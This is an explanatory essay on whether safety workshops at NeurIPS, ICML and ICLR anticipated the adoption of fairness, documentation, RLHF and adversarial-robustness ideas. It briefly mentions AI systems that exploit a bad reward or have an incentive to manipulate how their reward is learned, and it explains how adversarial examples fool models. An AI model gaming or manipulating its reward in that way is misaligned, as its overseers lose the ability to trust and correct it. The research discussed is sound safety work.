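# Did workshops at machine learning conferences predict which safety ideas were adopted?

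## Workshops at machine learning conferences, and what adoption means

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences rather than in journals. The three most influential conferences that cover the whole field are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, abbreviated NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each has a main track of papers that referees review in full and the conference publishes in its proceedings. Each also hosts workshops, which are smaller events on a single theme that volunteers propose and run, usually in the day or two after the main programme. Since 2014 many workshops have dealt with AI safety in a broad sense, including fairness, privacy, robustness (a model's ability to keep working on unusual, shifted or deliberately hostile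 inputs), interpretability (methods for explaining a model's outputs or understanding its inner workings) and alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend).

No known study directly tests whether workshops predicted which safety ideas were adopted. They may have, because a workshop can take up a theme within months, before there is enough work on it to fill a main-track session. The list of workshops could therefore be an early guide to where research, and later industry, will go. The evidence is scattered across paper counts, old workshop programmes and histories of single topics, and much of what can be concluded from it is inference.

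### How a workshop differs from the main track

A NeurIPS workshop lasts one day, with 7 to 9 hours of talks, posters and discussion. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) want the day spent on "work in progress and future directions", and they tell organisers to exclude finished work, including anything on the main NeurIPS programme. ICLR's chairs, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, are less strict about published work in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*. They also encourage every workshop to open a track for very short papers, with contributions such as a simple idea with a first test of it, a modest theoretical result, or a follow-up experiment on a published paper.

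Workshop papers get a lighter review than main-track papers. Organisers recruit their own referees, and the NeurIPS chairs expect three reviews per paper and at most three papers per referee. The main difference is the lower standard rather than the number of reviews, since a four-page draft can be worth discussing long before it is complete.

NeurIPS workshop papers are all non-archival, meaning that they stay out of the proceedings and do not count as formal publications. Organisers decide whether to post accepted papers on OpenReview, the website the conferences use for reviewing. This arrangement suits authors because main tracks generally refuse work that has already appeared in another archival venue. If a workshop published its papers formally, authors would lose the chance to send the finished version to a main track, and few would bring unfinished work. The organisers of the Mechanistic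 Interpretability Workshop, which covers the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, made the same connection in their newsletter *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), writing that their event is non-archival, "so we welcome work at any stage".

This flexibility makes dates harder to compare. In a notice for the previous year's event, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited papers then under review for the NeurIPS main track. The workshop and the main track could therefore review the same paper at the same time, so a workshop version is not always an earlier stage of a main-track paper.

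Researchers go to workshops to meet people as well as to get criticism. In the *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*, Zamzmi and colleagues want considerable free time between sessions "for individual exchange". According to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), a main goal of that workshop was to bring together two groups who seldom worked with each other, people concerned with the faults of present systems and people concerned with much more capable future systems. About 100 people came. A workshop can also give a small organisation a way into a large conference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had six papers at a single ICML workshop in 2026. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), their subjects included restrictions on AI research and the options that states lose by delaying regulation. A main-track referee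 might not regard these subjects as machine learning.

Organisers also use workshops to claim a topic as their own. Song, Wang and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, call their event "the first dedicated venue" for the safety and security of AI agents in real use. These agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as booking a trip through a web browser. Such claims warrant some caution, because the NeurIPS chairs require each proposal to explain why the field needs the workshop now and how it differs from the hundreds before it, which gives organisers a reason to describe their topic as new.

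### The main safety workshops, 2014 to 2026

Workshops were covering safety themes by 2007, when NeurIPS's *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* brought security and machine learning researchers together to discuss attackers who manipulate training data. A more continuous series of events began in 2014 with NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML), from which the independent fairness conference FAccT later grew. President Obama had requested a review of "big data" at the start of that year, and FAT/ML's organisers presented the workshop as a response to the resulting report's call for more technical expertise to fight discrimination. They wanted formal definitions of fairness and practical ways to test whether an existing classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) complies with a policy.

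More themes appeared in 2016. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists workshops on reliability, interpretability and differential privacy, which limits how much harm a person can suffer from having their data in an analysis, all on one day in June. The reliability organisers asked how anyone can be confident that a system that performed well in the past will do so on new or hostile inputs. Workshops titled *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* took up the same theme at NeurIPS that December and at ICML the following year. Interpretability also returned, first in NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, which NeurIPS's *NIPS 2016 Workshop Book* (2016) dates to 9 December, and then in ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* in 2017. The WHI organisers argued that an accurate prediction would do little to reassure doctors and judges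 who could not interpret it.

NIPS hosted two more workshops in December 2017. In *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, on 8 December, Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues complained that the field still had no clear formal definitions of a secure learning system. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, on 9 December, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues invited work on reward learning, in which a system is trained on a goal inferred from human preferences, demonstrations or feedback. Jacob Steinhardt helped to organise both workshops and the 2016 reliability workshop at ICML. Because their teams overlapped, the three workshops are weaker evidence of a general shift in the field than three organised by unconnected teams would be.

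Before 2019, ICLR had a single track for workshop papers and no workshops on particular topics. That year, Krakovna and her co-organisers ran *Safe Machine Learning* there, with a broad call for papers that covered fairness, robustness, interpretability, privacy and systems that exploit flaws in their stated goals. The organisers of the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS in 2022 put more weight on the far future. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), their announcement, described it as the first workshop at a top machine learning conference, to their knowledge, to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained their relevance to these risks.

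Workshops since 2024 have had narrower subjects and sometimes much larger crowds. ICML hosted the first on mechanistic interpretability in 2024 and NeurIPS (2025) the second, which drew over 600 people, according to a later edition's entry in ICML's 2026 programme. Technical AI governance, the study of tools such as evaluations and access controls that help people govern AI, had its first workshop in 2025 under Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*. Agents in the Wild has added editions fastest. The first, at ICLR in April 2026, received 235 submissions and included a panel discussion, ICLR's *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents* (2026). A second followed at ICML in July. The abstract of NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild* describes the risks as "no longer hypothetical". It is one of 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) has scheduled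 for 11 to 13 December 2026, in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta.

| Date | Conference | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | NeurIPS | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) |
| 23 June 2016 | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild; Human Interpretability in Machine Learning; Theory and Practice of Differential Privacy |
| December 2016 | NeurIPS | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
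| 9 December 2016 | NeurIPS | Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems |
| 2017 | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| 2017 | ICML | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning |
| 8 December 2017 | NeurIPS | Machine Learning and Computer Security |
| 9 December 2017 | NeurIPS | Aligned Artificial Intelligence |
| 2019 | ICLR | Safe Machine Learning |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | ML Safety |
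| 27 July 2024 | ICML | Mechanistic Interpretability (first) |
| 19 July 2025 | ICML | Technical AI Governance (first) |
| 7 December 2025 | NeurIPS | Mechanistic Interpretability (second) |
| 26 April 2026 | ICLR | Agents in the Wild (first) |
| 10 July 2026 | ICML | Mechanistic Interpretability (third); Technical AI Governance Research (second) |
| 11 July 2026 | ICML | Agents in the Wild (second) |
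| December 2026, scheduled | NeurIPS | Agents in the Wild (third), in Sydney |

### Workshop presence and two kinds of adoption

A topic has workshop presence in a given year if it has its own workshop or if organisers name it in a call for papers. A topic can meet this definition even if few of the accepted papers are about it. The organisers of Safe Machine Learning named both privacy and fairness in 2019, but of the 35 papers they accepted, one was about privacy and two were about fairness. Fourteen were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Absence is just as hard to interpret, because a topic with its own conference has less need of a workshop. For example, none of the 102 workshop titles for NeurIPS 2026 contains the word "fairness", but fairness has its own conference.

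Adoption in papers means a sustained rise in a topic's share of main-track papers. Share is a better measure than the number of papers because the conferences have grown so much. A topic that goes from 10 papers out of 1,000 to 20 out of 2,000 has twice as many papers, but its share is still 1%. The rise has to last because a one-year increase may reflect one influential paper and a burst of replies to it.

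Adoption in practice means that companies use an idea in how they train, test, document or release AI systems.

Research on hostile users shows that publication and adoption can differ widely. Much of the work on adversarial examples assumed that attackers make only changes that stay within a small fixed distance of the original input. At the 2019 workshop, as Krakovna reported, Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of the subject, urged researchers to consider threats beyond that assumption, and a panel recommended more realistic ones. Real attackers need not respect the limit, so many such papers could appear without giving any company a reason to change its tests. A company that sells a model over the internet, however, has to decide who may use it and whom to cut off, whether or not anyone publishes on the matter. Such access controls belong to technical AI governance, and in 2026 the organisers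 of the workshop on that subject still wrote in ICML's programme that their field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue" for its research.

### Preceding, forecasting and causing

"Workshops predicted adoption" can mean three things, each requiring different evidence. The weakest is that a topic had a workshop before it was adopted. Establishing this requires only the date of the topic's first workshop and the date when it began to rise in the main track or in company use. But almost any topic that became large was once small enough for a workshop, so a list of successful topics with early workshops is easy to compile and is weak evidence that workshops predicted adoption.

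Testing whether workshops predicted adoption requires counting the topics that had workshops but were not adopted. The hit rate, or the share of workshop topics later adopted, is informative only when compared with the adoption rate among topics without workshops. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 of 20 topics with workshops were later adopted, a hit rate of 60%. If 12 of 20 topics without workshops were also adopted, knowing whether a topic had a workshop would not have helped predict its adoption. If only 3 of those 20 were adopted, or 15%, topics with workshops were four times as likely to be adopted, and knowing which topics had workshops would have helped.

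Workshops may predict adoption without causing it, because chairs look for fresh and topical proposals (NeurIPS took 102 of 454 valid ones for 2026) and so favour subjects that researchers already find exciting. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), which announced the first workshop on that subject, called the event "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. It also called the event a good chance for "field building", so the organisers hoped it would have some influence too. To show that a workshop caused adoption, one would have to show that the topic would have spread less, or later, without it. This is hard to show for FAT/ML. The workshop came early in the history of fairness research, but its organisers said they were answering a call in a White House report, and the concerns behind that report could have produced both the workshop and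 the later papers.

There are three competing accounts of what happened, and different ones may be right for different topics. The first is that workshops gave people somewhere to show early work and meet each other, which led to main-track papers and company use. According to the second, researchers and companies took up a safety idea when a product or law made it urgent, with or without a workshop. The third is that workshops kept some ideas marginal, because giving them a separate venue reduced the pressure to include them in the main track.

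## The view that workshops prepared the way, and the history of fairness research

Supporters of safety workshops often assume that a topic starts in small meetings and moves to the main track once enough researchers take it seriously. The clearest statement of this view is in the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. In its chapter on fairness and related subjects, *Technical AI Ethics*, Ngo (2023) wrote that NeurIPS topics which gain wider acceptance "often filter out of smaller workshops and into the main track", or else move to specialised conferences. For example, several NeurIPS workshops had dealt with privacy since 2018, and by 2022 Ngo saw the discussion shifting into the main track. The evidence was the number of papers per year in the workshops and the main track. Such counts can show that one total rose after the other, but not that any particular idea moved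 from a workshop into the main track.

Some organisations have funded workshops on this assumption. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge co-sponsored *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* at NIPS in 2016. Its staff wrote that these regular workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. They added that the 2016 event, with 29 papers, had encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on safety. CSER was judging a project it had sponsored, and it did not name anyone who took up safety because of the workshop.

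Reports from people who attended are more mixed. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out six papers relevant to long-term safety, two from the main conference and four from workshops. One of the main-conference papers, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was about machines that learn what a person wants from demonstrations meant to teach them. A workshop paper with two authors in common used a variant of the same model to study whether robots should have off switches. This idea moved from the main track to a workshop, the opposite of the route Ngo described. In her report on the following year's conference, Krakovna judged that near-term safety was already mainstream. Fairness had had workshops since 2014 and interpretability since 2016, so the timing is consistent with the view that workshops prepared the way. But this is one attendee's impression, and it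 doesn't show what caused the change.

### How a workshop could lead to adoption

None of these writers explains how a workshop would lead to later adoption, but the steps are easy to reconstruct. People who work on the same problem in different fields often use different words for it and never find each other's papers. A workshop's title gives them a common term to search for and use in their own work. At the workshop, a doctoral student with an unfinished paper on an unfamiliar subject can present it to an audience that chose to come, instead of sending it to a few main-track referees who may not see the point of it. If the speakers include well-known researchers or employees of large companies, the student also has some evidence to show a supervisor that the subject is respectable.

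A single meeting may produce only acquaintances. If it happens every year, people begin joint projects and plan papers for the next one. Some of them later become referees for the main track, and because they know the topic's terms and earlier work, they are less likely to reject a paper on it as off-topic. Companies can join at any stage, since their researchers attend the workshops and the companies hire students who have presented there.

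The management scholars Joseph Lampel and Alan Meyer have described something similar in other industries. They use the term "field-configuring events" for conferences, trade shows and award ceremonies where people from separate organisations meet and help to shape a new profession, technology or market. The term implies that the event changes the field. For a workshop, that needs evidence, because the same people might have met anyway. If the account is right, workshop speakers should later become organisers and referees, and at least some ideas should have been first presented at workshops. Fairness research is a good test case because its workshop series grew into a large conference and left good records.

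### From FAT/ML to FAccT

Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt ran the first FAT/ML workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014. Cathy O'Neil, who had left a job in industry in 2011 to study how mathematical models can harm people, sat on the closing panel. She described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). When she left her job, she wrote, she knew of nobody else considering these questions. The workshop drew a large crowd, and she credited Barocas and Hardt with bringing together people from law, computer science and policy.

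Several talks presented well-advanced research. Michael Tschantz described experiments in which he and Anupam Datta created fake web users who differed only in gender and recorded the adverts Google showed them. The "men" saw far more adverts about jobs paying over $200,000, although most of these adverts were for career coaching. Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues had worked on programs that sort job applications. Deleting an applicant's race from the data does not hide it if a postcode gives it away, and they had defined precisely when all such clues were gone. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that an organisation could use to prove it had applied the same algorithm to everyone.

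Two other speakers, David Robinson and Harlan Yu, worked with civil rights groups and policy makers in Washington. According to O'Neil, they had been an important part of the White House review of big data, which the workshop's organisers said they were answering. The workshop was not a fully independent starting point, since some of the people who had helped produce the government's call for research came to Montreal to discuss the response.

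The workshop also had some backing from a large company. Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, gave an invited talk, which Microsoft Research publicised in *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. In *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, a near-transcript of the talk, Wallach remarked on the "very diverse backgrounds" of her audience and looked forward to what would come of their meeting. She also argued that bias, privacy and fairness were new problems for computer scientists but old ones for social scientists, in a passage that The Living Library reprinted under the same title.

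FAT/ML met every year until 2018, though not always at a machine learning conference. The second edition accompanied ICML in 2015. FAT/ML's *3rd Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2016) announced the third for 18 November 2016 in New York, alongside a meeting of the Data Transparency Lab, so that year's workshop was not on the programme of NIPS, ICML or ICLR. The fourth took place in August 2017, and the fifth returned to ICML in Stockholm in July 2018. The organisers addressed the 2016 call to "researchers and practitioners", and by the fifth edition FAT/ML (2018) had added policymakers. Papers were still only four pages long and non-archival.

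By then the community had its own conference. The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now called FAccT, met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. In a press release that January, the organisers said they expected over 450 people and that the conference built on the success of FAT/ML and on workshops about recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. Google and Facebook were among the funders. Registration filled up, and the organisers opened a waiting list.

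Many of the people from the 2014 workshop in Montreal were still involved when FAccT met in 2018. ACM FAccT lists Barocas as general chair that year, Friedler as one of two programme chairs and Datta as a chair of the track on theory and security. The conference accepted 17 papers. Three of the papers in its published proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), had authors who had spoken at the 2014 workshop, and one of the three was about discrimination in online advertising, the subject of Tschantz's talk. This is good evidence that repeated meetings kept a group together and that some of its members went on to decide which papers to accept, though at a new conference and not at NeurIPS or ICML. The older conferences did become more receptive, and *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) describes both as open to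 computational research on fairness in their main tracks as well as in special tracks and workshops. But the overlap of people between the workshop and FAccT cannot explain that change.

The new conference became affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, in 2019, and took the name FAccT immediately after its 2020 meeting in Barcelona. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), an attendee's account, describes separate tracks for computer science, for law, and for the social sciences and humanities. The organisers had also added sessions for criticism of the field itself, an idea they took from a 2018 NeurIPS workshop, *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning*. So a NeurIPS workshop was still influencing the fairness community after that community had started its own conference.

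FAccT grew from 17 accepted papers in 2018 to 325 in 2026. This comparison is safer than Ngo's report that accepted submissions rose tenfold between 2018 and 2022, because the underlying chart has 71 for 2018 and so probably counts authors or their affiliations. According to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026), the chairs chose the 2026 papers from a record 985 submissions, 21% more than the year before, with the help of 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, who oversee the reviewing. The largest group, 115 papers, was about how to evaluate AI systems, and another 30 were mainly about law and policy. The meeting took place in Montreal, where FAT/ML had begun.

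### Datasheets and model cards

Growth in papers does not show that companies used the ideas. The datasheet did reach companies. It is a document that records why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses to avoid. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended use. Machine learning had no such standard, although a model can fail badly when its training data do not match the conditions in which people use it.

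Gebru and colleagues presented their proposal for datasheets at the fifth FAT/ML workshop in July 2018. It suited the event, whose organisers had promised to focus on how people collect and measure biased data. But datasheets already had an audience. The team had put a draft online on 23 March, and dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers sent comments.

Company staff tried the idea at around the same time. Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, saw where the questions failed, and reworded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also broke up a section on law and ethics, because the teams answered such questions more readily while describing the data. On the advice of lawyers, they removed direct questions about compliance with regulations. In a later version of the paper, they reported that Microsoft, Google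 and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets inside product teams. Most workshop papers do not get as far as a pilot, though a pilot is still short of routine use.

The workshop probably had little to do with those pilots. Four of the seven authors worked at Microsoft Research, so the proposal could have reached Microsoft without a public event. One of the four was Wallach, the invited speaker from 2014. FAT/ML may have kept her in touch with people outside the company who shared her interest, which may have helped shape the project, but she might have worked on documentation with her colleagues anyway.

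Model cards have a slightly different history, as they seem to have had no earlier workshop version. A model card is a short document that comes with a trained model and describes its intended uses and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, several of them at Google, presented the idea in Atlanta on 29 January 2019, in the main programme of the conference that ACM FAccT now runs. Gebru was also an author of this paper, and she and her datasheet co-authors describe it as a follow-up to their own work.

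Supporters of workshops can claim some credit for model cards, because the conference grew out of FAT/ML and its referees were ready to accept a paper about documentation. But Mitchell and her colleagues could probably have published elsewhere, which would reduce that credit. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman published a similar proposal for language datasets in a computational linguistics journal, and IBM researchers proposed "factsheets" for AI services the same year. With several groups working on similar documents, some form of documentation would probably have reached companies without FAT/ML, though perhaps later or in a less consistent form.

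Companies responded even faster to a study of face analysis. At the 2018 conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems performed worse on women and on people with darker skin, and worst of all on darker-skinned women. Benthall recalled in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that they also said some of the companies had improved their systems in response before the conference presentation. He added that some people in the audience found it hard to celebrate a better tool for automated surveillance.

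Members of the FAccT community have also doubted the conference's influence. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, classified the 224 papers the conference published between 2018 and 2021 and sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. They found that 69% of the papers dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability. Most of the accountability work proposed auditing tools or industry standards, and little of it dealt with regulation or enforcement.

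Questionnaire respondents rated research on new algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit and clearly lower for its effect on society. They generally thought that the conference's work had influenced practice less than they had hoped. Several complained that researchers kept improving technologies without asking whether anyone should use them, and some worried about the influence of large companies on the conference. One feared that a separate venue would isolate people who cared about values from the rest of computer science. Respondents were more positive about contact between disciplines, giving the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for how far it had exposed its members to ideas from other fields.

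Only 60 people (6.5%) replied, and they chose to take part, so the averages may not represent the community. The respondents praised the conference for bringing disciplines together, which O'Neil and Wallach had also valued in the first workshop, rather than for its practical influence. Their answers still matter for the argument about workshops because most of them had a stake in the conference and might have been expected to overstate that influence.

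### What the workshop added to existing research

Fairness research was already several years old in 2014. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace a "trickle of papers" back at least to 2008, when Dino Pedreschi and colleagues published on discrimination-aware data mining, the search for patterns of unfair treatment in data. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a literature survey, dates the field to about the same time and describes a slow start. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a formal definition under which an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. Answers had therefore already been published when the organisers of FAT/ML asked in their call what a meaningful formal property of fairness would be.

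Fairness research also has a much older history outside computing. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) explains that the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 shaped how the public understood unfairness, and that researchers then developed ways to measure it in educational tests and hiring. By the 1970s they had found that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, which computer scientists later rediscovered for algorithms. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) credits this earlier research with many of the concepts used now, but adds that it ended without agreement on what fairness is or whether it can be measured.

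The research that speakers brought to Montreal did not depend on the workshop either. According to Haverford College's *Our Research on Algorithmic Fairness*, Friedler and her colleagues published "Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" in the proceedings of KDD, a leading data mining conference. The paper appeared in 2015, within a year of the workshop, so much of the work must have existed by the time she spoke. KDD had published a paper on discrimination by Pedreschi and colleagues in 2008, so Friedler's team already had a fully reviewed conference that accepted such work.

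Defenders of the workshop can accept all of this. They reply that FAT/ML brought together work that had been scattered across data mining, theoretical computer science, law and the social sciences, and that a scattered subject grows slowly however good the individual papers are. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) takes this view, describing the research community as having begun "to crystallize" with FAT/ML. The 2018 proceedings give the view some support, since they include a paper by Dwork and others on fair classifiers, one on the political philosophy of fairness and one on the legal right to an explanation. Before 2014, researchers working on these topics would have had little reason to attend the same event.

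The timing also fits this reply. In October 2018, Chouldechova and Roth dated an "unprecedented explosion" of academic interest to the previous two years, and FAT/ML had met at least twice before those two years began. But *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* credits civil society investigations from the same period as well as the workshop. One of these was a 2016 study of software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Laufer and colleagues found that of 75 FAccT papers that relied on existing public datasets, 17% used the data from that study.

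It is therefore easier to argue that FAT/ML built the fairness research community than that it produced the field's ideas. Formal definitions of fairness and the first methods for removing bias came before the workshop, and companies had datasheets before they appeared on its programme. Without the workshop, it is harder to imagine FAccT in its present form, with organisers who had worked together since 2014 and referees from several disciplines. Friedler would probably still have published at KDD, and legal scholars would still have written for law reviews, but they might have taken several more years to start reading each other's work.

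## The view that products and laws drove adoption

Companies may have adopted many safety ideas because a product failed without them, customers asked for them, or a law required them. For example, the companies whose face-analysis systems Buolamwini and Gebru tested were selling products that made more mistakes about some people than others, so they had a reason to act whether or not the problem was discussed at a conference. On this view, researchers see the same products and laws, so they write papers and propose workshops on subjects that are already getting more attention.

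Ordinary software security has a similar history. In July 2001 a worm called CodeRed attacked Microsoft's web server software through an error in a single line of code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that in January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix its known security faults. The Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks that engineers carry out while writing software, grew out of that effort, and 122 organisations used some form of it by 2020.

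Laws can also drive adoption. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses the types and quantities of data used to train that model. Researchers had been asking for documentation of training data since at least 2018, but companies can refuse such requests.

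If products and laws drive adoption, the dates when companies start using safety ideas should follow product releases and new laws more closely than workshops. Ideas that no company needs should also go unused, however many workshops cover them.

### Reward learning, from Atari games to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This works well when the reward is easy to define with a formula, as with the score in a game. Nobody has a good formula for rewarding a robot that scrambles eggs, and a robot that maximises a bad one may do something its designers did not want.

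*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the reward formula with human comparisons. A program plays an Atari game or controls a simulated robot, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the better clip. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher total scores to the clips people prefer. The first program then practises with those scores as its reward. All three steps run at once, so people keep judging the newest behaviour, and the program has less chance to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

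The reward model turns scores into predictions about people. If it gives two clips totals of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The team also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which caps predictions at 95% and limits how much one careless answer can distort the scores.

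The method needed little human time. Contractors typically took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and each experiment with human judges used 30 minutes to 5 hours of their work. That was enough to learn most of the standard tasks the team tried. With about an hour of human time, the team also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they had no reward formula.

Christiano and colleagues worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and neither company was selling a chatbot in 2017. They gave a safety reason for the research, citing recent concern that AI systems would pursue objectives different from ours. They acknowledged that others had considered the basic approach, and listed experiments with human feedback going back to 2009. Their contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

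Workshops had a small part in this. Krakovna noted that Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike had a paper at *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* in December 2016, about systems that learn what their reward is while trying to earn it, and so may have an incentive to manipulate the learning. Six months later Leike was the second author of the paper on human preferences. At the December conference, Chelsea Finn and colleagues also presented a way to learn rewards from limited human feedback, at a workshop on deep reinforcement learning rather than on safety. Christiano and colleagues later cited this work as part of a trend towards reward learning with large networks.

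But the main conference also had a paper on reward learning in 2016 and accepted the human preferences paper in 2017. *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, the workshop that invited work on reward learning, took place in the same week as the conference that December. The human preferences paper had been online for six months by then, so reward learning was already gaining attention.

The next steps happened mostly inside OpenAI. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He and a colleague tried the method on a small language model in mid-2017, but the results did not justify a larger attempt. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving built a bigger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites two other steps: a 2018 study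 that combined comparisons with demonstrations in Atari games, and a 2020 paper on writing summaries. Dario Amodei co-wrote both, as well as the 2017 paper, so a fairly small group carried the idea forward.

By then OpenAI had paying customers, who wanted the model to answer their questions. A language model learns to predict the next words in text, so it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its paid service. To train it, people first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its own answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, and then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which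 had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was trained in almost the same way, and anyone could use it through a chat window.

Demand explains the method's later spread much better than its early development. Rival companies had an obvious reason to copy it once ChatGPT had succeeded. But people at OpenAI had worked on it, mainly for safety reasons, for about three years before the company sold access to any language model.

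Soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano and a critic argued about whether other companies would have developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) anyway, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic pointed out that no other laboratory focused on building more capable models had set up its own system for such training, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano replied that others would have tried, and that if companies had not adopted RLHF, it would have been because a cruder method worked just as well. He thought that training ChatGPT only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

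The critic later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a counterexample. It behaved much worse than ChatGPT and had apparently received only the simpler training, though this was an outsider's guess about what Microsoft had done. Christiano's view deserves some caution because the two were debating whether his research had done harm by speeding up AI, which gave him an incentive to play down its importance.

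Human comparisons are now one of several kinds of feedback. In December 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model compares answers using written principles, which replaces much of the human labour. By 2025 companies were also rewarding models for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports alignment improvements at stages from choosing the initial training data to grading answers during reinforcement learning. Every large developer now has a commercial reason to do this kind of work, because a model that ignores its users' intentions is hard to sell.

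### Adversarial examples and the companies that ignored them

Papers on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a model, came early, but most companies took little notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the problem and suggested that adversarial images are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, even though there is one very close to virtually every image in the test set.

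A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adversarial examples work mainly because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight, with average size m, and adds up the results. An attacker who changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the total, raises it by ε × m × n. With many thousands of pixels, this can be a large change even though nobody would notice the change to any one pixel. Neural networks are more complicated, but they argued that these networks behave similarly enough to have the same weakness. They used this explanation to produce adversarial examples quickly, then added the examples to a network's training. This technique, called adversarial training, reduced the network's errors on handwritten digits.

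ICLR accepted the two papers for its main track in 2014 and 2015. *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* began in 2016 and *Machine Learning and Computer Security* followed in 2017, so neither workshop could have led to them. The 2007 NeurIPS workshop on adversarial environments came earlier, but it dealt with attackers who manipulate training data.

Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. At each one they spoke to a developer of the models and to whoever was responsible for security, sometimes the same person. All 28 thought the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of such attacks. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones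 and wanted guidance. (The paper's introduction puts the number lacking tools at 25 out of 28, which doesn't match its results.) One security analyst thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware.

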